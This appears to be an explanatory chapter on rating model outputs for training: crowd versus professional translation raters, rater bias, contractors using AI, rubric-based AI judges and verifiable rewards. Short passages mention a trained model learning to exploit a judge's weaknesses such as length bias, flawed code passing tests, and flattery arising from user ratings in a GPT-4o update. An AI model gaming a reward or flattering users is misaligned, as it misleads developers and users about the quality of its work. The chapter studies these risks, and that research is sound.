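Researchers detect over-optimisation by asking people whether the output is still improving, but the answer can depend on whom they ask. Hurried raters may give nearly the same score to two translations that a professional would score very differently.

The best judge depends on the kind of error. A program works well when someone can define the right answer in advance. Finding subtle errors of meaning takes qualified people with enough time. Spotting unnatural wording also takes people, because nobody has managed to define it for a program. AI models can stand in for people at much lower cost, but they miss many of the errors that experts find.

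### Professionals and crowd workers

For its 2020 campaign, WMT had crowd workers rate nine translations from Chinese into English. The workers didn't see the Chinese text, and compared each translation with a professional's English version instead. They ranked the one translation by another professional last.

In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) had the same translations rated by professional translators who could see the source text. The professionals ranked both human translations above those from all eight machine systems.

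That comparison changes both the raters and the method. A second test is fairer because crowd workers and professionals both saw the source and used the same scale from 0 to 6. For Chinese to English, the crowd workers ranked the human translations second and seventh out of ten, while the professionals ranked them first and second. The crowd workers also hardly distinguished between good and bad systems. Their average scores for English to German ranged from 4.85 to 5.31, while the professionals' ranged from 3.32 to 5.16.

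One of the German translations was deliberately free, made by linguists who reworded an existing human translation as much as they could while keeping its meaning. WMT's own raters, a mix of researchers and translators, ranked it last of ten, and the crowd workers ranked it fifth. The professionals ranked it third, behind two other human translations and ahead of every machine translation. Freitag and colleagues conclude that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check against the source. A model trained on their preferences would learn to translate more literally, which could make its translations less natural.

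Most of the automatic metrics in the study agreed with the professionals' ranking better than WMT's human ratings did, so human judgment is not always a better standard than automatic metrics.

Professionals also differ from one another. Six of them marked errors in the Chinese-to-English translations, and the strictest gave 3.4 times as many penalty points for fluency as the most lenient. For accuracy the ratio was 1.8. (In English to German, both ratios were just under 2.)

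Even when experts notice awkward wording, the scoring scheme may give it little weight. Fluency errors made up 34% of the errors marked in English-to-German translations, but raters classed fewer than 2% of these as major, compared with 24% of accuracy errors. A major error usually carries five times the penalty of a minor one, so fluency accounted for about 13% of the penalty points given to machine translations.

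### Six minutes instead of 34 seconds

*Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* tested what professionals find when they have more time. Its researchers, most of them at the Russian technology company Yandex, took 497 English passages from WMT's 2024 campaign, each translated into Russian by a professional and by seven leading systems. Thirteen professional translators marked the errors, graded each from 1 to 5 for severity, and scored accuracy and fluency separately. The researchers call this method RATE.

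A second group, made up of in-house evaluators, used almost the same method as the original campaign. They had advanced English, but the researchers did not require them to have a degree or experience in translation.

| Raters | Median time per passage | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Original WMT campaign | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators | 2.5 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators using RATE | 6.3 minutes | 4.66 |

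Most of the increase in errors had already appeared with the in-house evaluators. Better selection and more time seem to have mattered more than the new method or professional status, although we can't separate the effects of selection and time in this study. The professionals also used a different method from the in-house evaluators, so we can't tell how much professional training added.

The professionals marked more errors than the in-house evaluators, but that doesn't necessarily make their list more correct. They marked 65% of the errors that the in-house evaluators had marked, and either missed the other 35% or didn't consider them errors. The in-house evaluators marked 52% of the errors that the professionals had marked. When two in-house evaluators rated the same passage, their marks overlapped by 59%.

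Separate scores for the two qualities showed a difference that an overall score would have hidden:

| Translation | Accuracy | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Dubformer | 83.7 | 84.1 |
| Claude 3.5 | 82.4 | 78.8 |
| Professional's translation | 80.8 | 87.1 |
| GPT-4 | 78.1 | 74.8 |
| Yandex | 73.9 | 82.8 |

The two best machine systems were more accurate than the human translator but less fluent. Averaging the accuracy and fluency scores gives both Dubformer and the human 83.9, which makes them look equal. The original campaign's scores for the same passages showed no reliable difference between the human translation and those of six of the seven machine systems.

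These results cover one language pair, one human translation of each text and systems from 2024. Current models may well have closed the gap in fluency, and a better human translator might have been more accurate. The finding about raters will probably hold true for longer than the ranking, because it doesn't depend on which systems were best at the time.

The professionals earned twice the in-house evaluators' hourly wage and took about 2.6 times as long, so each judgment cost roughly five times as much. For InstructGPT, raters ranked at least four outputs for each of about 33,000 prompts, which would take almost 14,000 hours at 6.3 minutes per output. This helps explain why companies use quicker judges for training and save the most careful ones for tests.

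### Agreement and shared mistakes

Ouyang and colleagues used a screening test to choose InstructGPT's contractors, and any two of them agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Contractors who had not taken the test, and who supplied no training data, agreed slightly more often, at 77%. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time.

To see what 73% means, suppose every comparison has a better answer and each rater finds it with the same probability p, independently of the others. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong:

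P(agree) = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 73% then implies that each rater is right about 84% of the time. A majority vote of three raters would be right about 93% of the time, so a company could make its ratings considerably more reliable by collecting more votes.

Having three raters vote on an answer only works if they make different mistakes. If all three wrongly believe that cracking your knuckles causes arthritis, they will all vote for the wrong answer.

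Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) found in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* that raters share some mistakes. They had one group of crowd workers rate 900 texts for overall quality and another mark ten kinds of error in the same texts. Refusals to answer lowered the overall score most. Factual errors and misrepresentations of information in the request lowered it much less. The crowd workers also agreed less about factual errors than about refusals, which anyone can spot without research.

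Hosking and colleagues told models to write either cautiously or assertively, hid these instructions from the crowd workers who rated the answers, and checked a sample of the answers themselves. The workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more in assertive answers. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, but the researchers found fewer, probably because the cautious answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

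The researchers knew what they were testing when they checked the answers, so their error count is not an independent standard. But they and the crowd workers disagreed even about whether cautious or ordinary answers contained more factual errors, which general leniency alone wouldn't explain. Adding more crowd workers wouldn't remove this bias, and reward models inherit it. Llama 2, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers got similar quality scores, but it is only one model, and something other than RLHF may explain the difference.

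Raters' general impressions can also affect their judgment of specific qualities. Crowd workers marked more factual errors in texts that answered a different request from the one shown, even though an irrelevant answer can still be factually correct. Separate scores for accuracy and naturalness are useful, but they may not be independent.

The instructions given to judges also matter. Ouyang and colleagues had contractors put helpfulness ahead of truthfulness and harmlessness when these aims conflicted in judging outputs for training, but reversed that priority for the final evaluations. InstructGPT was therefore trained to a somewhat different standard than the one its makers cared about most.

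### Raters who use AI

Some feedback that is supposed to come from humans is generated by AI. Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, reports that several contractors working on OpenAI's models lost their jobs for using AI to do the work. One contractor said this happened "all the time". According to an internal document, the projects can involve more than ten thousand people.

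Other contractors check the work for signs such as repetitive words or suspicious speed. Their instructions forbid them to use AI-detection programs, described as unreliable, or even to correct their own comments with Grammarly. The recruitment company Mercor, which employed two of Cox's sources, said it removes anyone it catches.

The report relies on a few anonymous contractors and leaked documents, so it can't show how common the practice is. Surveys of other online workers give very different figures. In *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), 38.8% of respondents on Amazon's Mechanical Turk said they had used a language model, though the researchers suspect that some of them were clicking at random. No respondents on Prolific, a rival site, said they had used one. But *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 34% of Prolific participants admitted using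 one for open-ended questions. These figures also concern surveys and written answers. Raters who only click on the better of two replies have less reason to ask a chatbot, though those who must also write a critique may be tempted.

Another contractor, who had worked for various AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one. A few people like this do limited damage. If careful raters prefer the better answer 80% of the time and 5% of raters choose the opposite of what a careful rater would, the better answer still wins 77% of comparisons.

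If many human raters used the same chatbot to make their judgments, the effect could be worse than random errors, because the chatbot's preferences would skew the ratings in one direction. The developer would be paying for human feedback but training on AI feedback without knowing it, so it couldn't correct for the chatbot's known habits.

### One translation at a time, or several?

A developer also has to decide how many outputs to show a rater at once. In *Contrastive ESA*, Zouhar, Grundkiewicz and colleagues (2026) varied how many translations appeared on the screen together. Professional translators judged ten Japanese translations of the same English material, nine by machines and one by a person. They marked errors and scored each translation from 0 to 100.

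| Translations shown together | Time per passage | Average gap between two raters' scores | Errors marked per passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 77.8 seconds | 20.0 | 1.9 |
| 2 | 55.4 seconds | 19.0 | 1.3 |
| 3 | 53.7 seconds | 17.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 59.3 seconds | 19.0 | 1.6 |

Showing raters three translations at once cut the time by 31% and brought their scores closer together. Part of the time was saved because raters needed to read the source only once.

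Raters also marked fewer errors, although Zouhar and colleagues had expected that finding a mistake in one translation would help raters find mistakes in the others. The raters may have saved some of the time by searching less thoroughly. Even the slowest format in this study took far less time than RATE, but the two studies aren't directly comparable because they used different languages and systems.

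A translation's score usually fell by about half a point when it appeared beside stronger translations, which is less than most of the differences between systems. Grouping translations at random spreads this effect across all the systems.

The format may have mattered more for the human translation. It ranked fifth when raters saw translations one at a time and third when they saw three or four together. The difference could be due to chance, since the test had only 97 passages.

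For training, scoring two translations side by side has an advantage over picking the better one, because the scores show how the two compare and whether either is good enough to use.

### AI judges with written instructions

Developers can ask a language model to make the comparisons instead. The model needs a standard to judge by, which developers usually write down. The standard may be a list of general principles, such as choosing the answer that is less likely to mislead. Anthropic used such a list in constitutional AI, a method it published in 2022. The standard may also be a rubric, a task-specific checklist that assigns points to each item.

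A rubric for the cook's sentence about star fruit and fish curry could give two points for star fruit, two for fish, one for curry and one for natural English. Gemini's fluent version, "I am going to cook a dish with bamboo shoot and fish", would get three of the six points, while a clumsy but accurate translation would get five. Unlike a choice between two translations, the rubric shows what went wrong, and its author decides openly how much accuracy and naturalness count.

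A written rule can specify what a judge should look for, but the judge still has to know which ingredient the cook mentioned. A judge that understands the language no better than Gemini did may give full marks to the bamboo shoot answer.

The RATE study gives some idea of how many translation errors automatic judges miss. It tested XCOMET, a learned metric, and GEMBA-MQM, which prompts OpenAI's GPT-4o to mark errors under the MQM scheme. Of the errors that the professional translators had marked, XCOMET found 33% and GEMBA-MQM, an AI judge from 2024, found 44%. The original campaign's hurried human raters had found only 21%, while the more careful in-house evaluators found 52%.

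The comparison doesn't count false alarms, however, so a judge that marked every word as wrong would score 100%. GPT-4o is also well behind current models, which probably find more errors.

AI judges may be more reliable about overall quality than about naturalness. In Amazon's test of Hindi translations, Claude Sonnet 4.5's ratings showed nearly the same overall improvement as the human translators' ratings, but less than half as much improvement in fluency. This is only one test, but it suggests that a company should compare its AI judge with people on each measure separately.

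The main advantage of AI judges is that they cost less than human raters. They are also fast enough to score every output during reinforcement learning, which no team of human raters could do. But with so many outputs scored, the model being trained can learn to exploit the judge's weaknesses, such as a bias toward long answers.

### Answers that a program can check

For some tasks, a program can check the answer, so no human or other model has to judge it. If a model has to multiply 1241 by 123, the program can give it a reward of 1 for 152,643 and 0 for anything else. If the model has to write code, the program can run that code on test inputs and check the results. Researchers call these verifiable rewards. They are inexpensive and consistent, and a confident tone doesn't affect them.

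Automatic checks test only what someone has specified. A model can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning and still get the full reward. A faulty program that fails on one input in ten has a 35% chance of passing ten random tests, and one that fails only on unusual inputs may pass nearly every time. People still have to choose the problems, work out the answers and design good tests, but they do this before the model responds, and once per problem instead of once per output.

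A program can check some parts of a translation, such as whether it is in the right language, keeps a figure such as 152,643, and uses a company's approved term for a product. It can't confirm that the translation keeps the full meaning, because a sentence has many correct translations and nobody can list them all.

Naturalness is even harder to check automatically. "My teacher is nice" is natural only because English speakers talk that way, so any test of naturalness has to draw on what people say or how they react. Reward models and classifiers can learn from either, but they give only an estimate, and the model being trained can exploit its errors. In the Korean speech experiment, rewarding accurate transcription, which a program can check, made the voice sound much less natural.

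Programs can still catch particular symptoms, such as the word "galactic" in story after story, once someone has noticed them.

### Who judges what in 2026

Automatic checks now supply much of the reward for mathematics and code, and AI models supply many of the preferences for open-ended answers. Some developers also use AI judges for testing, as Cohere did with its translation model, although WMT still used human raters in 2026.

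People also still judge ordinary conversations. In *Inside 'Project Lily'*, Cox (2026) describes leaked documents about hundreds of contractors who read real ChatGPT conversations, summarize what the user wanted in each, then rate and critique several possible replies. Under the guidelines, contractors should look for accurate help in a "clear, natural and appropriately warm" style, and mark down flattery and replies in which ChatGPT presents itself as a person. Anthropic told Cox that it uses human review too.

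The summary step addresses a weakness that Ouyang and colleagues had acknowledged in InstructGPT, whose raters had to guess what a user meant by a request. Users know what they meant, and they later learn whether a recipe worked or a letter got a reply. But their thumbs-up ratings contributed to the flattery in the GPT-4o update, so a company has reason to also ask people the answer wasn't written to please.

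Having contractors judge real conversations puts users' privacy at risk, because the conversations can include personal details. OpenAI removes usernames and filters the text, but admits that its filter makes mistakes. Contractors may also lack the knowledge to check a medical or legal answer.

Companies rarely publish how much weight they give each source of judgment in training. The documents show that OpenAI still pays people to judge whether replies sound natural. They don't show how much those ratings change the model, or whether an AI judge could now replace these raters.

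A company can test that last question on its own outputs. At RATE's pace, professionals could re-rate 500 passages in about 53 hours. Comparing their marks with those of the cheaper judge would show which errors that judge misses and where it marks errors that aren't there. The company could then have people check the kinds of text where the cheaper judge does worst.
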